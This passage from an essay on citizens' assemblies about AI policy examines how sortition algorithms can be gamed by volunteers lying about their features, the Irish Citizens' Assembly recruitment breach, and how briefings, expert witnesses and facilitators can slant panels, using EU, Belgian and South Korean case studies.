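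- *External manipulability* is the largest cut that the coalition can impose on the chance of someone outside it. The four honest less concerned volunteers each had a chance of 2/4, which falls to 2/5, a loss of 10 points.
- *Composition manipulability* is the largest number of seats, on average, that the coalition can win for one group at the expense of others. The liar is really more concerned, so people with that view now hold 8.4 seats on average instead of 8.

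A firm would probably care most about the panel's composition, because it wants sympathetic members and has little reason to care which sympathetic people are chosen.

No selection algorithm can remove the incentive to lie about which group one belongs to. If a group is underrepresented in the pool, the organiser can fill its quota only by giving its members better odds, so a person can improve their chance of selection by falsely claiming to belong.

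The organiser of an AI assembly faces this problem when deciding whether to balance the panel by attitude to AI. Enthusiasts and opponents may make up most of the panel if there is no such quota, but a quota lets a supplier's employee improve their chance of selection by claiming whichever attitude is scarce, perhaps indifference. When the stakes are high, setting quotas only on features the organiser can check, such as age and address, is safer. The organiser can still survey the panel's attitudes and publish the answers so readers can see any skew.

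### Why a fair algorithm can guarantee a liar a seat

Many different lotteries can satisfy the same quotas, and the choice between them affects how much a volunteer can gain by lying. The best-known method, Leximin, makes the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer as high as possible, then does the same for the second lowest, and so on. The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits panels, had used it more than 40 times by June 2021. Leximin replaced an older method, Legacy, that gave some volunteers almost no chance. Another method, Nash Welfare, maximises the geometric mean of all volunteers' chances. Both Leximin and Nash Welfare protect the volunteers with the lowest chances, but neither does much to limit how high a volunteer's chance can be.

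Flanigan and colleagues proved that under either method a single liar can go from no chance to a guaranteed seat, however large the pool. An invented AI panel illustrates the proof. The organiser wants ten members, split evenly between graduates and non-graduates, and also between people who worry about AI and people who do not. The pool contains 800 worried graduates, 100 unworried graduates, 100 worried non-graduates, and no unworried non-graduates. Both quotas can be met only if the panel has as many worried graduates as unworried non-graduates, so none of the 800 worried graduates can have a seat.

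One of the 800 now claims to be an unworried non-graduate. A panel has room for one worried graduate if it includes the liar, and otherwise for none, so the other 799 share at most one seat. Each can have a 1 in 799 chance only if the liar sits on every possible panel. Leximin raises the smallest chances first, so it guarantees the liar a seat. Nash Welfare does the same, because the gain to 799 people with tiny chances outweighs everything else in the average.

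A method that minimises the largest chance resists this lie well. It would give the liar a chance of about 5%, the same as the unworried graduates and the worried non-graduates. But each of the other 799 would have a chance of only about 1 in 16,000. Flanigan and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions about the pool, a method of this kind reduces a liar's possible gain in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of volunteers, and that no algorithm of the type they studied can do better. But when they tried it on the pools of eight real panels, it left at least one volunteer in each pool with no chance of selection.

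They also tested simple lies on the same eight pools. Lying about a single feature still worked under Leximin and Nash Welfare even after they copied each pool many times to make it larger. So did giving the scarcest answer to every question, which takes only a rough idea of who tends not to volunteer.

### Two compromises

Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, proposed a method called Goldilocks that penalises chances that are too high as well as those that are too low. When an organiser draws a panel of k people from a pool of n, the average chance is k/n. Goldilocks chooses the lottery with the smallest value of

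max / (k/n) + γ × (k/n) / min

where max and min are the largest and smallest chances in the pool, and γ (gamma) sets how much weight to give to low chances. Baharav and Flanigan mostly set γ to 1, which treats being ten times above the average as equally bad as being ten times below it.

Under Goldilocks, c colluding volunteers in a pool of n can provably raise any one member's chance of selection by at most a constant multiple of √c/n. Under Leximin and Nash Welfare, the gain can reach a constant multiple of c/n. The difference matters most when there are many colluders. If they make up a fixed share of the pool, enlarging the pool reduces their possible gain under Goldilocks but not under Leximin.

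The Goldilocks guarantee holds only if every honest volunteer fits on at least one valid panel, which is not true of the 800 worried graduates in the invented pool. The coalition must also be small compared with n_min, the number of people who share the rarest combination of features. When n_min is small, the limit becomes 1/(n_min − c), which can be large, so a rare group is open to exploitation under any algorithm.

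In *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026), de Azevedo and Gölz gave every panel that meets the quotas the same chance of being chosen. This maximises entropy, a measure of randomness. Drawing whole panels at random until one met the quotas would give the same chances but take far too long, so their program counts the valid panels and uses the counts to draw one. The organiser can adjust only the quotas, which removes one source of suspicion. The outcome is also as unpredictable as the quotas allow, which makes it harder to bribe members in advance. De Azevedo and Gölz proved that, as pools grow, the method achieves the best possible rate on all three measures of manipulability.

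In a pool of realistic size, lying can still bring a large gain even under a method with the best possible rate. The results for each method on the invented AI panel are shown below. The larger pool has ten times as many people of each kind as the smaller one, but still only one liar.

| Method | Liar's chance, pool of 1,000 | Liar's chance, pool of 10,000 | Chance of each other worried graduate, pool of 1,000 |
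|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin or Nash Welfare | 100% | 100% | 1 in 799 |
| Maximum entropy | 68% | 17% | 1 in 1,170 |
| Goldilocks, γ = 1 | 28% | 9% | 1 in 2,800 |
| Minimising the largest chance | 5% | 0.5% | 1 in 16,000 |

The example is deliberately extreme, and the methods differ less on real pools. Baharav and Flanigan tested Goldilocks on nine real pools. In seven, its smallest and largest chances of selection were both within 10% of the best possible. In the hardest case, its largest chance was 1.38 times the lowest achievable, compared with 3.5 times for Leximin. In four of the nine, every method they tried gave the same largest chance, so the quotas and the pool determined it.

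The maximum-entropy program could draw a panel for 78 of 86 real assemblies, and the eight it failed on all had at least eight quota features. De Azevedo and Gölz compared fairness on the 47 assemblies that all the main methods could handle. On average, the volunteer least likely to be chosen had an 8.0% chance of a seat under Leximin, 7.7% under Goldilocks, 3.4% under maximum entropy and 2.1% under Legacy. Under each of the four methods, at least half of the panels had a volunteer who was certain or practically certain to get a seat.

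Goldilocks is the best default for an organiser worried about lying, though maximum entropy is easier to explain to the public. With any method, the organiser can calculate each volunteer's chance of being selected before the draw and verify the details of anyone whose chance is close to 100%. The organiser should also check anyone whose combination of answers is unique. In the eight pools that Flanigan and colleagues studied, no real volunteer had the scarcest answer to every question. These checks need tact, since honest people with rare combinations are often the ones the organiser worked hardest to reach.

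These methods deal only with lies about features. A plant who gives a true age, address and education has the same chance of being selected as any similar volunteer.

### Seven recruits in Ireland

The best-documented breach of a lottery happened at Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016–18, where a recruiter bypassed the random selection. The Assembly, whose work led to the country's referendum on abortion, had 99 citizen members and a chairperson, the retired judge Mary Laffoy. Interviewers from RED C, a market research company, recruited the members by calling at homes. Under rules the Assembly had agreed with RED C, each interviewer started from a random address in an assigned district, tried houses at fixed intervals and filled quotas for sex, age and social class. Nobody could volunteer, and interviewers could not recruit friends or relatives together.

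In December 2017 the assembly needed 13 new members for a meeting in January. Three recruiters found six in the agreed way, according to RTÉ News' *Citizens' Assembly agreed with recruiters' pay rise*. Newstalk reported from RED C's audit that a fourth found the other seven by asking friends and family whether they knew anyone who fitted the quotas, and then interviewed those people by telephone. With the assembly's agreement, RED C had raised the recruiters' pay for this search because it was late and complicated.

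The assembly's secretariat discovered the breach after the meeting, through a random check of recruitment. By then all seven had voted on 14 January 2018. Of the 99 members, 87 attended that weekend and 84 voted, so the seven made up one in 12 of the voters. Laffoy removed them. The Citizens' Assembly's *The Manner in which Referenda are Held & Fixed Term Parliaments* (2018) records that the assembly also set aside every result with a margin of less than 14. This was a sensible test, because seven people switching sides would change a margin by 14. Four results failed it, including a 56% vote in favour of allowing early voting in referendums.

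No firm with an interest in the votes was involved, and nothing in the assembly's account suggests that the seven were plants. RED C suspended one recruiter, who it said had acted without permission, according to The Irish Times' *Seven Citizens' Assembly members not randomly recruited*. So this was a breach of the rules, not capture, but an interested party with influence over that recruiter could have filled seven seats in the same way.

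The selection process was most vulnerable when it replaced members who had left. The Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members* reports 53 replacements, 20 of them for people who had agreed to join but never attended a meeting. The assembly had recruited 99 substitutes at the outset, but it ran for 18 months rather than the year members had been told to expect, and had to keep recruiting. The large original draw took two months and attracted public attention, whereas the December search was small and hurried, and one person recruited 7% of the membership over Christmas.

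RED C's call centre contacted recruits afterwards, and its checks included whether they had been properly recruited. This should have caught the problem, but a check from outside the company caught it instead. RED C then audited its own recruitment over the whole life of the assembly and declared the incident isolated. The Pro Life Campaign had its own reasons to distrust an assembly that had dealt with abortion, and its spokesperson told RTÉ News that a thorough, transparent investigation was needed. An audit by the company at fault was unlikely to satisfy such a critic, and an independent one would have cost little compared with the assembly itself.

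In the final report, Laffoy recommended that future bidders for the recruitment contract describe their validation checks in advance, and that recruits sign their questionnaires at the first interview. Laffoy also suggested a maximum term of six months, which would address the cause of the breach by reducing the number of replacements.

### What a few plants can do

The damage plants can do depends on the voting rule. If a proposal needs 80% of 100 votes, 21 members can block it. But an interested party needs far fewer than 21 plants, because some honest members will oppose the proposal anyway. With ten plants voting against it, a proposal fails even if 79 of the other 90 members (88%) support it, and with five plants it fails even if 79 of the other 95 (83%) do. In Snohomish County, where 29 people voted, six could have blocked any recommendation.

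Plants gain much less when they want something to pass. Ten plants in favour still need 70 of the other 90 members, or 78%, barely less than the 80% needed without them. A high threshold therefore favours a party that wants nothing to change. On AI, this will often be a developer facing a new rule, but it could equally be a campaign group defending an existing ban. Under a simple majority, ten plants can block a proposal that 50 of the other 90 members support, or pass one that only 41 support. An organiser should publish the count for every proposal, including those that failed, so readers can see how few votes decided it.

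Plants can also influence discussion. If ten of 100 members are plants and the organiser seats people at random, a table of eight has about a 58% chance of including at least one plant (1 − 90/100 × 89/99 × ... × 83/93). With fixed seating, an honest member has a 54% chance of sharing a table with a plant. Reseating everyone at random for each of four sessions raises the chance of doing so at least once to about 95%, but makes each encounter shorter. Reseating is usually still better, because it prevents a plant from trying to sway the same seven people all weekend and gives more members a chance to notice someone repeating a prepared line.

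An interested party would find it very hard to get ten plants through an honest national draw. If one household in 2,500 receives an invitation, a firm would need about 250,000 willing households to get 100 people into a pool of 1,000 and expect ten seats. A compromised recruiter, a badly controlled replacement and an approach to members after selection are more realistic dangers, and an auditor with limited time should check for these first.

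### Checks on members, and what they cost

An identity check confirms that the person who arrives is the one selected and that nobody has entered the pool twice, but it also deters some of the people organisers most want to reach. Snohomish County's organiser made an effort to invite people without permanent addresses, and requiring a passport and a utility bill would have wasted much of that effort. Organisers could accept a letter from a care provider or a shelter instead.

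Checks on employment and interests need more thought. The Irish assembly excluded members of the national parliament, journalists, market researchers and anyone who was, had been or planned to be an advocate for a group campaigning on the assembly's topics. Interviewers asked about advocacy at recruitment, and the call centre asked again afterwards. People with strong views could still take part if they weren't advocates.

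An AI assembly could reasonably exclude anyone whom a developer, a supplier or a campaign group pays to influence AI policy. It should not exclude everyone who works in technology, because they belong to the public too and critics could fairly complain if they were absent. It could ask them to declare their employers and cap their share of seats at roughly their share of the population. Shareholdings are harder to handle because many people own part of an AI company through a pension fund without knowing it, but asking about large direct holdings would be enough.

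A determined plant will lie in answer to all such questions, but a signed declaration is still useful because it gives the organiser clear grounds to remove a member who lied and to recount the votes without them. The questions also raise a privacy risk, since in a small town someone's employer, age and district may together identify them. To limit this risk, the organiser can put the detailed questions only to selected members and their alternates, have an independent body hold the answers, and fix a date for deleting them. The organiser should also count how many people withdraw when asked these questions, because some may leave because they distrust officials, not because they have ties to a firm.

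Ireland published each member's name and general area, which lets journalists look for undisclosed ties but also lets lobbyists identify members to approach. If the organiser withholds the names until after the final vote, outsiders can't use the list to reach members while they deliberate. Journalists could then expose a planted member only after the vote, but the Irish margin test shows that an assembly can still correct its results at that stage.

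#### Drawing the panel in public

A public lottery protects against an organiser who picks favourites. In the usual method, which Baharav and Flanigan describe, software produces a list of panels, usually 1,000, that all meet the quotas. The organiser publishes the list with code numbers instead of names, then draws one panel live, for example with numbered balls. Volunteers can count the panels that include their own number. Someone who appears on 80 of the 1,000 has an 8% chance of being chosen, and someone who appears on all 1,000 is easy to spot.

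This is cheap, and if the list contains only code numbers, it reveals little about anyone. Maximum entropy requires a longer list because it spreads the odds over a huge number of panels. De Azevedo and Gölz calculate that, for a pool of 1,000, a list of 10,000 panels keeps everyone within 2.5 percentage points of their proper chance of selection, with 99% confidence. But a public lottery proves only that the last step was random. It would not have exposed the Irish recruiter, and it cannot show that the people behind the code numbers told the truth.

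#### Larger and less skewed pools

Volunteers gain less by lying when the pool is larger. If the climate panel had 200 volunteers in the same proportions, eight less concerned and 192 more concerned, a more concerned volunteer would have a 4% chance of selection by answering honestly and a 22% chance (2/9) by lying. The gain from lying would fall from 32 percentage points to 18. Flanigan and colleagues concluded from their tests on real pools that even doubling the usual pool size would help substantially. With Leximin, however, a larger pool may make no difference, so an organiser that pays for more invitations should also change the algorithm.

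To get twice as many volunteers, an organiser generally has to send twice as many invitations and then turn more people away. The organiser can also reduce the skew by dropping a quota on a heavily skewed feature or by persuading more people from scarce groups to volunteer. Payment helps persuade them. The Irish assembly paid its members no fee and acknowledged that they might have a stronger civic interest than the public as a whole. Laffoy's report notes that recent British assemblies paid £150 or £200 a weekend, partly to attract people who would not come for the subject alone. A fee also gives people a reason to lie to get in, but a few hundred pounds is trivial compared with what an AI developer might have at stake.

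#### Alternates drawn in advance

The risk from replacement members is the easiest to reduce, since the organiser can draw alternates at the same time as the panel, from the same pool and under the same scrutiny. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) reports that some organisers draw a complete duplicate panel and pay its members to attend on the first day. Others recruit extra people from groups whose members they expect to drop out.

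Across 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada, Assos and colleagues found higher dropout rates among young people, indigenous people, racial minorities, people with less permanent housing and those with the least education. Their method uses data from past assemblies to estimate how likely each kind of member is to leave, then chooses the set of alternates that would best restore the quotas. On real data, it kept panels more representative than existing practice did, with fewer alternates to pay.

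The method assumes that members leave independently of one another. That is reasonable when members leave because of illness or a lack of childcare, but not when someone is pressing members of one group to quit. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2026), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, choose the original panel so that it stays as representative as possible after dropouts, even if an adversary determines who is likely to leave. They also try to keep volunteers' chances of selection roughly equal.

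Even a full set of alternates can run out, as Ireland's did. Before the first meeting, the organiser should therefore fix the order in which alternates step in, lodge the list with someone outside the recruitment company, and set a date after which nobody new may join. A later cut-off keeps the panel closer to its quotas but may let people vote who missed some of the evidence. The Irish assembly chose an early cut-off for abortion, replacing no members from the end of its February 2017 meeting until it had finished with the subject, because newcomers would have missed too much. It had 95 members for the final meeting on abortion in April.

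## Briefing materials, expert witnesses and facilitators

Even a fairly selected panel relies mostly on what its members already know and what the organiser gives them. An organiser can sway opinion without making a false statement, by leaving out a subject, choosing which example comes first, deciding who counts as an expert, answering a question too late to be useful or cutting a speaker short. Most of this also happens in good forums, because someone has to choose the subjects, examples and experts.

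### What experiments have found

Framing means stressing some aspects of an issue so that people judge it by those aspects. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. Of those told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble. Of those told that 400 would die under the same programme, only 22% preferred it. Each person answered alone and saw only one description.

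Discussion can weaken such effects. James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson (2003) gave people newspaper-style articles on campaign finance reform that stressed either free speech or the power of special interests. The framing effect persisted when people talked with others who had read the same article, but disappeared in groups that mixed readers of both. Druckman (2004) found a similar pattern with choices like the disease problem.

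This is encouraging for assemblies only if members have heard different things. In most forums everyone reads the same booklet and listens to the same speakers, which makes them more like the groups where discussion didn't help. Members can sometimes supply the missing frame from experience, but this is easier when the subject is schools or buses than when it is a technology few of them have used.

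Briefings may also matter more than the discussion that follows. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer (2003) tracked a citizens' jury in Queensland on the future of a road through rainforest, and found that jurors' opinions changed mostly while they were taking in information, before the formal discussion. The jury had only 12 members, so this is weak evidence at best.

A deliberative poll around New Haven, Connecticut, supports the idea that unsettled views are easier to change. To separate the effect of each discussion, Cynthia Farrar and colleagues (2010) had half the participants discuss a local airport first and the other half start with tax revenue sharing between towns. Discussion barely changed views on the airport, which was already a prominent issue, but it changed views on the less prominent issue of revenue sharing much more. Many AI policy questions are closer to revenue sharing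 in this respect.

Witness order may matter less than expected. Mikko Leino and colleagues (2022) studied an online Finnish mini-public on COVID-19 restrictions and found that neither the experts' fields nor the order in which they appeared had a systematic effect on members' views. This may be because members could question the experts. None of these experiments tested the effect of excluding critics entirely, which is the simplest way to slant a panel.

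### The European panel on virtual worlds

*Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026) gives the most detailed account of slanted information in technology forums. Petit and Oleart attended every session of two panels, took field notes, talked to organisers and members, sorted the experts by employer and coded the recommendations by theme. They concluded that both panels amounted to citizenwashing because the panels built support for existing EU policy that suits large technology companies.

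The European Commission held a citizens' panel on virtual worlds (the metaverse and related technology) over three weekends between February and April 2023. It invited 150 people from all 27 member states. Attendance fell from 139 at the first session to 127 at the last, according to the Commission's *European Citizens’ Panel on Virtual Worlds* (2023). Missions Publiques, a French participation consultancy, helped organise the panel. Petit and Oleart report that it had lobbied the Commission for a panel on technology before the Commission chose the topic.

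Members received a booklet before the first session, the European Commission's *European Citizens Panel virtual worlds* (2023). Its first example of a benefit was trying on clothes virtually when shopping online, followed by uses in medicine, education, culture and fitness. Petit and Oleart found that the briefings said little about who owns the technology, how it makes money, or the energy and raw materials it needs. Members are unlikely to ask for a rule on supply chains if nobody has mentioned them.

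The order of work also mattered. On the second day, before they had learned much about the subject, members cut up magazines to make collages of a utopian and a dystopian 2050. These visions became the basis for the recommendations. On the third day, the expert committee answered members' questions in a 90-minute plenary that included an improvised comedy act. On the last day of group work, one member was still asking what the metaverse was. Members sent in more than 150 written questions over the whole panel. They got written answers to 30 between the first two sessions, and experts dealt with the rest in person.

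At the second session, Renault's director for the industrial metaverse spoke as an expert, and the organisers played a three-minute company film celebrating Renault's use of virtual worlds in its factories. Petit and Oleart report that nobody told members the film was promotional or offered another view. Renault could reasonably explain how it uses the technology, but the organisers could have said in one sentence that the film was promotional and invited a speaker from a union at one of the plants.

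Petit and Oleart are rightly more troubled by the Commission's role than by Renault's. The Commission's digital department, DG Connect, was writing a policy on virtual worlds. It also helped draft the panel's remit, recruit speakers and answer members' questions, and had an official on the expert committee.

### The Belgian panel on AI

Belgium's foreign ministry convened 60 residents in Brussels between February and April 2024, during its presidency of the EU Council. Missions Publiques was again one of the organisers, but this time there was no briefing booklet. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union (2024) explains in *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* that the organisers wanted to start from what members thought and felt, and believed a formal presentation of AI and its challenges would have imposed a framework on the panel.

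The idea is attractive, but it meant that members got their first shared picture of AI from demonstrations of 15 applications, in fields such as health, defence and job placement. They received a general introduction to AI and the EU's AI Act a month later, at the second weekend. People who demonstrate a product usually show it working, so an organiser that gives no briefing leaves the demonstrators to shape members' first impression of AI.

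The organisers also circulated a list of books, films and television series. It included *Tools and Weapons*, co-written by Microsoft's president, *The Coming Wave*, by a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, *Blade Runner 2049* and *Black Mirror*. Petit and Oleart call this a blend of "corporate hagiography and dystopian narratives". That is a little unfair to *The Coming Wave*, which argues at length that AI needs to be contained. But the list offered members the views of executives and screenwriters, and a short explainer by a consumer group would have been more useful than either.

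More than 40 experts took part. Petit and Oleart found that most came from universities, consulting and business, and that trade unions and critical groups working on data rights, labour and digital justice were missing. Such groups were easy to find, since several were publicly criticising the AI Act at the time.

The most serious finding is that the organisers changed the experts for the last session. They told the researchers that they were worried about how critical members had been in the early sessions and wanted to "re-balance" this. According to Petit and Oleart, no expert had attacked AI head-on, so the organisers were correcting the members' own opinions. The change would have been reasonable if members had heard only from critics. In their published account, the organisers say only that the last group of experts gave "critical evaluation and feedback".

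Those members did become warmer towards AI. The organisers asked them the same questions at the start and the end, with answers on a five-point scale. Average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, and agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. Trust in the EU institutions fell slightly, from 3.5 to 3.4, so members had not become more trusting in general. The organisers took the figures as confirmation that citizen panels transform people. A slanted list of speakers could equally explain them, and without a control group nobody can tell which explanation is right.

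### Does the charge of citizenwashing hold?

Petit and Oleart's evidence is strong on how the organisers ran the panels, but weaker on whether this changed what members concluded.

Their reading of the virtual worlds recommendations is partly wrong. They state that only one of the 23, on recyclable equipment, mentioned binding legislation, and that only one, on energy use, mentioned penalties. The published text contains more of both:

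- Recommendation 7 asks for new regulations and a compulsory consent mechanism that companies would have to use.
- Recommendation 17 asks for an EU legal act on the personal data companies may collect.
- Recommendation 19 asks for a regulation on digital identity and anonymity, with sanctions for service providers that break it.

Members also rated the last two, on identity (5.4 on a six-point scale) and data (5.3), above public funding for virtual worlds (4.8). The averages are close, so the ranking shouldn't carry much weight, but it doesn't suggest that anyone had talked members out of regulation. Petit and Oleart also point out that over a quarter of the recommendations dealt with research, innovation, development and the labour market, so most were on other subjects.

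The Belgian panel's nine messages are similarly mixed. Like the government, members wanted much more investment in European AI and worried about falling behind. They also called monopolies a danger to democracy, proposed financial penalties for AI uses that fail an environmental assessment, and suggested a robot tax and a basic income. Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* notes that members were stricter than the AI Act on deepfakes and on human involvement in decisions. The organisers' press notice, which Press Club Brussels Europe carried, openly presented the environment, deepfakes and economic systems as the urgent concerns. Petit and Oleart's complaint that the visions gave little attention to social and environmental effects is hard to reconcile with the text.

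The study also had no comparison group, so nobody knows what either panel would have recommended after hearing a union official or a digital rights lawyer. In Belgium the researchers could follow only the French-speaking working groups, although 35 of the 60 members were Dutch speakers. They did attend the interpreted plenaries and report that similar arguments came up in both languages. They also judged the panels by how closely the results matched EU policy. Steering would produce such a match, but it would also appear if many Europeans wanted their continent to invest in technology.

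The evidence is stronger for a narrower charge, that the Commission chose the convenient recommendations after the panel had finished. It published its strategy on virtual worlds less than three months after the panel's last session, and its report on the panel lists the recommendations that the strategy's actions address. These concern funding, cooperation with companies, teacher training, health research and EU leadership, but the list leaves out the energy penalties and the compulsory recycling rules. An auditor should check for this kind of selection separately from any steering of members before they made their recommendations.

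A sponsor accused of influencing a panel through its choice of experts could test the accusation fairly easily. The virtual worlds panel had 12 working groups. Its organizers could have randomly assigned six to hear from a critic and six to hear from a Commission official before drafting. Comparing the drafts would have shown how much the choice of expert mattered. Each half could then have heard the other speaker before voting.

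### Two hostile camps in South Korea

South Korea took the opposite approach in 2017 and let the opposing sides write much of the material. President Moon Jae-in had promised to move the country away from nuclear power and had halted work on two half-built reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. After protests, the government set up a committee to run a deliberative poll on whether to finish them, which Participedia, an online encyclopaedia of public participation, describes in detail. The 471 participants spent a month reading, watching online lectures and asking questions, ending with a three-day meeting in October.

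Participants received a 70-page sourcebook. The committee wrote two neutral chapters, and each side wrote one making its case. A random half of the copies had the two partisan chapters in reverse order. At the final meeting, each small group asked each side one question. Each side had two minutes to answer, two to rebut the other side's answer, and one for a last reply. The Diplomat (2017) reported that competing experts also gave lectures and took questions.

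Both camps fought over almost every part of this process. The day before participants first met, the opponents of the reactors threatened to leave, complaining that the committee had gone back on the rules for the sourcebook. The industry's representatives denied this in the Korean Nuclear Society's *시민행동 측은 국민을 대표하는 시민참여단에 대한 예의를 지키고 공론화 결과에 승복할 수* (2017). The two sides had agreed that if they could not settle a disputed claim, a footnote would give the other side's view. The day the sourcebook came out, the society attacked it in a press release, *원칙과 공정성을 지키지 못한 시민참여단 숙의자료 유감* (2017). By its count, the opponents had accepted two of its 19 objections to their chapter, allowed footnotes for five, and left the other 12 claims unchanged.

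The society was an interested party, but its list gives useful examples of how accurate numbers can mislead. The opponents wrote that Japanese electricity prices had risen by 4% for households and 16% for industry between 2010 and 2014. The society replied that the rises were 25% and 38% when measured in yen. The lower figures came from converting each year's price into dollars while the yen was losing value. The opponents also cited a simulation in which people needed more than 22 hours to get away from the plant, compared with an official estimate of five and a half. The simulation assumed that 1.7 million people would leave in private cars with no traffic control, while the official estimate covered 158,000 people and assumed that the police would close roads.

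According to Participedia, a panel of nuclear experts had checked the numerical claims, although the society said that hardly any fact-checking had taken place. Checking the arithmetic would not have caught either problem, because each figure was correct on its own assumptions. The remedy is to print the assumption next to the number. Nobody checked the non-numerical claims. The society tried and failed to get the opponents to remove testimony about dying children, which came from Svetlana Alexievich's book on Chernobyl. The society called the book a novel, but it is an oral history. The testimony was a legitimate part of the case, but participants would have benefited from a sentence on what scientists can and cannot attribute to the accident.

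Corrections also came late. The Korean Nuclear Society asked for a fact-checking committee at the beginning of August in *공론화위원회 산하에 팩트체크위원회 구성해야* (2017). On 8 October, five days before the final meeting, it was still disputing claims in one of the opponents' video lectures. According to the society, one of these claims overstated a payment to an American contractor a hundredfold (Korean Nuclear Society, 2017).

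Even so, the result is hard to attribute to the sponsor. In the committee's surveys, support for finishing the reactors rose from 36.6% at the start to 44.7% when the final meeting opened and 59.5% at the end. Opposition also rose, from 27.6% to 30.7% to 40.5%, as undecided people made up their minds. Moon's government had wanted to stop the reactors but resumed construction after losing. However, 53.2% of participants also wanted the country to use less nuclear power in the long run, which suited the president's wider policy. The industry's representatives accepted the outcome but still complained about unverified data and limits on experts.

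AI forums can copy the reversed chapters and timed rebuttals now, but they will find it harder to reproduce a yes-or-no question with two organised camps. A briefing on AI would need at least four chapters to represent a company that wants no rules, a company that wants rules its rivals can't afford, a union and a group seeking a pause. The Korean Nuclear Society could also answer its opponents from public tables, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency's list of reactors, whereas much of the equivalent information about an AI system, such as how often it failed its developer's own tests, may exist only inside the company.

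### Company witnesses

An assembly on AI therefore has to decide what to do about the people who know most and have most to gain. The simplest option is to exclude them. South Korea partly did this when the committee asked two ministries to stop the state reactor operator and government-funded institutes from working for the pro-construction side. According to the Korean Nuclear Society (2017), the committee did so at the opponents' request, while the government kept promoting its own anti-nuclear policy. The committee had a fair reason to keep public money out of one camp, but it also excluded some of the best-informed people in the country.

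Excluding AI companies would be a greater loss to members, because no public institute could take the companies' place. It would also achieve less than it seems to. In the Belgian panel, Microsoft had two people on the list of speakers and advisers and a third on the seven-member oversight committee. Its president's book was on the reading list, and a trial of automatic transcription used its software. Nothing suggests that the company used any of this to influence the panel, but a ban on company witnesses would have affected only the two people on the list of speakers and advisers.

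Pairing a company witness with a critic lets members hear what the company knows and gives them someone who can spot a weak answer. This works only if the critic has seen the company's evidence beforehand. Suppose a developer tells members that its system refuses 99% of dangerous requests. A critic who hears this for the first time on stage can say only that outsiders have not confirmed it, which sounds weak against a specific figure. The organiser should therefore collect the company's factual claims and supporting documents a couple of weeks ahead, give both to the critic, and tell members which claims the company declined to document. Pairing one witness with one critic also suggests that expert opinion is evenly divided, so members need to know roughly how many specialists hold each view.

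Members can also call witnesses themselves, which takes the decision away from an organiser who may have a client to please. But people can only ask for someone they have heard of, and the best-known names in AI are mostly executives and bestselling authors. The Belgian organisers let members choose the themes, but the speakers who responded to them still included nobody from a union. A long list of possible witnesses would help, compiled by groups that disagree with one another and giving each person's employer, funding and main position in a line or two. Members also need to make their requests early, because a witness requested at the last session comes too late to be useful.

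For most AI assemblies, the best arrangement is to have company witnesses answer factual questions that nobody else can, with a prepared critic beside them, and to reserve about a third of the hearing time for witnesses the members choose. A company bidding for a contract that depends on the outcome should answer only in writing, because it has too much to gain from winning members over in person.

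### Auditing a witness list

An auditor can use the published agenda to check a witness list in an afternoon. For the second session of the virtual worlds panel, for example, the Commission published the speakers, their employers and the time slots. Nine people shared 145 minutes on 10 March 2023. The table divides each slot equally among its speakers, but the minutes are estimates because the slots included questions.

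| Employer | Speakers | Minutes | Share | What to ask about money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | One director | 40 | 28% | Was the department writing the policy? (Yes) |
| Businesses and people who work with the technology | Renault, an independent consultant, a virtual-reality artist | 40 | 28% | Who are their clients? |
| Research institutes | Rathenau Institute, Leibniz Institute | 26 | 18% | Do companies fund any of the research? |
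| Civil society, city networks and journalism | European Citizen Action Service, Sharing Cities Alliance, International Consortium of Investigative Journalists | 39 | 27% | Which foundations, members or public bodies pay? |

By this count, the outside speakers were more varied than Petit and Oleart's description suggests. Renault had about 12 minutes and used a quarter of that time for its film. The Commission's director had 40 minutes alone to present the EU's declaration of digital rights. Across all three sessions, 11 of the 24 named speakers worked for the Commission, although some only welcomed people or said goodbye. None of the 24 came from a trade union or a consumer organisation.

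The auditor should then count the time spent on anything other than speeches. Each member spent an hour at an exhibition where businesses ran six of the nine stands. If members divided the hour evenly among the stands, they spent 40 minutes with those businesses, as long as they spent listening to everyone in the table's second row. Counting only speeches would therefore have missed half of the commercial time.

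Witnesses' funding usually takes more work to establish than other details about them, because organisers rarely publish it. The European Citizen Action Service, for instance, is a civil society group that has received EU grants, and it spoke to a panel run by the European Commission. The grants do not make it a mouthpiece for the Commission, but organisers could have told panel members about them in one sentence. Organisers can get most of the information they need by asking each witness to list employers, clients and grants from the past three years, and they can print the replies in the programme.

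The same exercise reveals less about the Belgian panel. The organisers thank 35 guest speakers and advisers by name. Twelve came from companies and an industry federation, 11 from universities and research institutes, and seven from government bodies. Three worked at one hospital and one at a coding school, and one has no stated employer. This supports Petit and Oleart's point about missing groups. But the list mixes people who spoke with people whom the organisers only consulted, and gives no times, so the count would give a minister who spoke for an hour the same weight as an adviser consulted by phone.

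Last, the auditor should write down the two or three strongest objections to the sponsor's preferred outcome and check whether anyone on the list would have made each one, because a list balanced by employer can still contain nobody who thinks the project is a bad idea.

### What facilitators cut short

A facilitator makes dozens of small decisions an hour about who speaks next and what is off topic. Petit and Oleart saw one of these decisions go wrong in Belgium. After a talk on AI in defence, a member remarked that speakers kept mentioning the war in Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI against Palestinians. A moderator interrupted the member and called on someone else. The expert later acknowledged the point briefly. A moderator short of time might do this to anyone, but everyone in the room also learned from the interruption which examples were awkward. Facilitators in Snohomish County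 may have sent a similar signal when they discouraged talk of data centres.

Facilitators often write the first draft too. In the virtual worlds panel, each of the 12 groups had a professional facilitator and an assistant, usually a student or trainee, who kept time, took notes and combined the results into shared documents. Their instructions were to bring out disagreements and to promote consensus. These goals conflict when time is short, and a facilitator who has to hand in an agreed text will tend to choose consensus. Members should see the notes on a screen as the facilitator types them, and be able to add a dissent in their own words.

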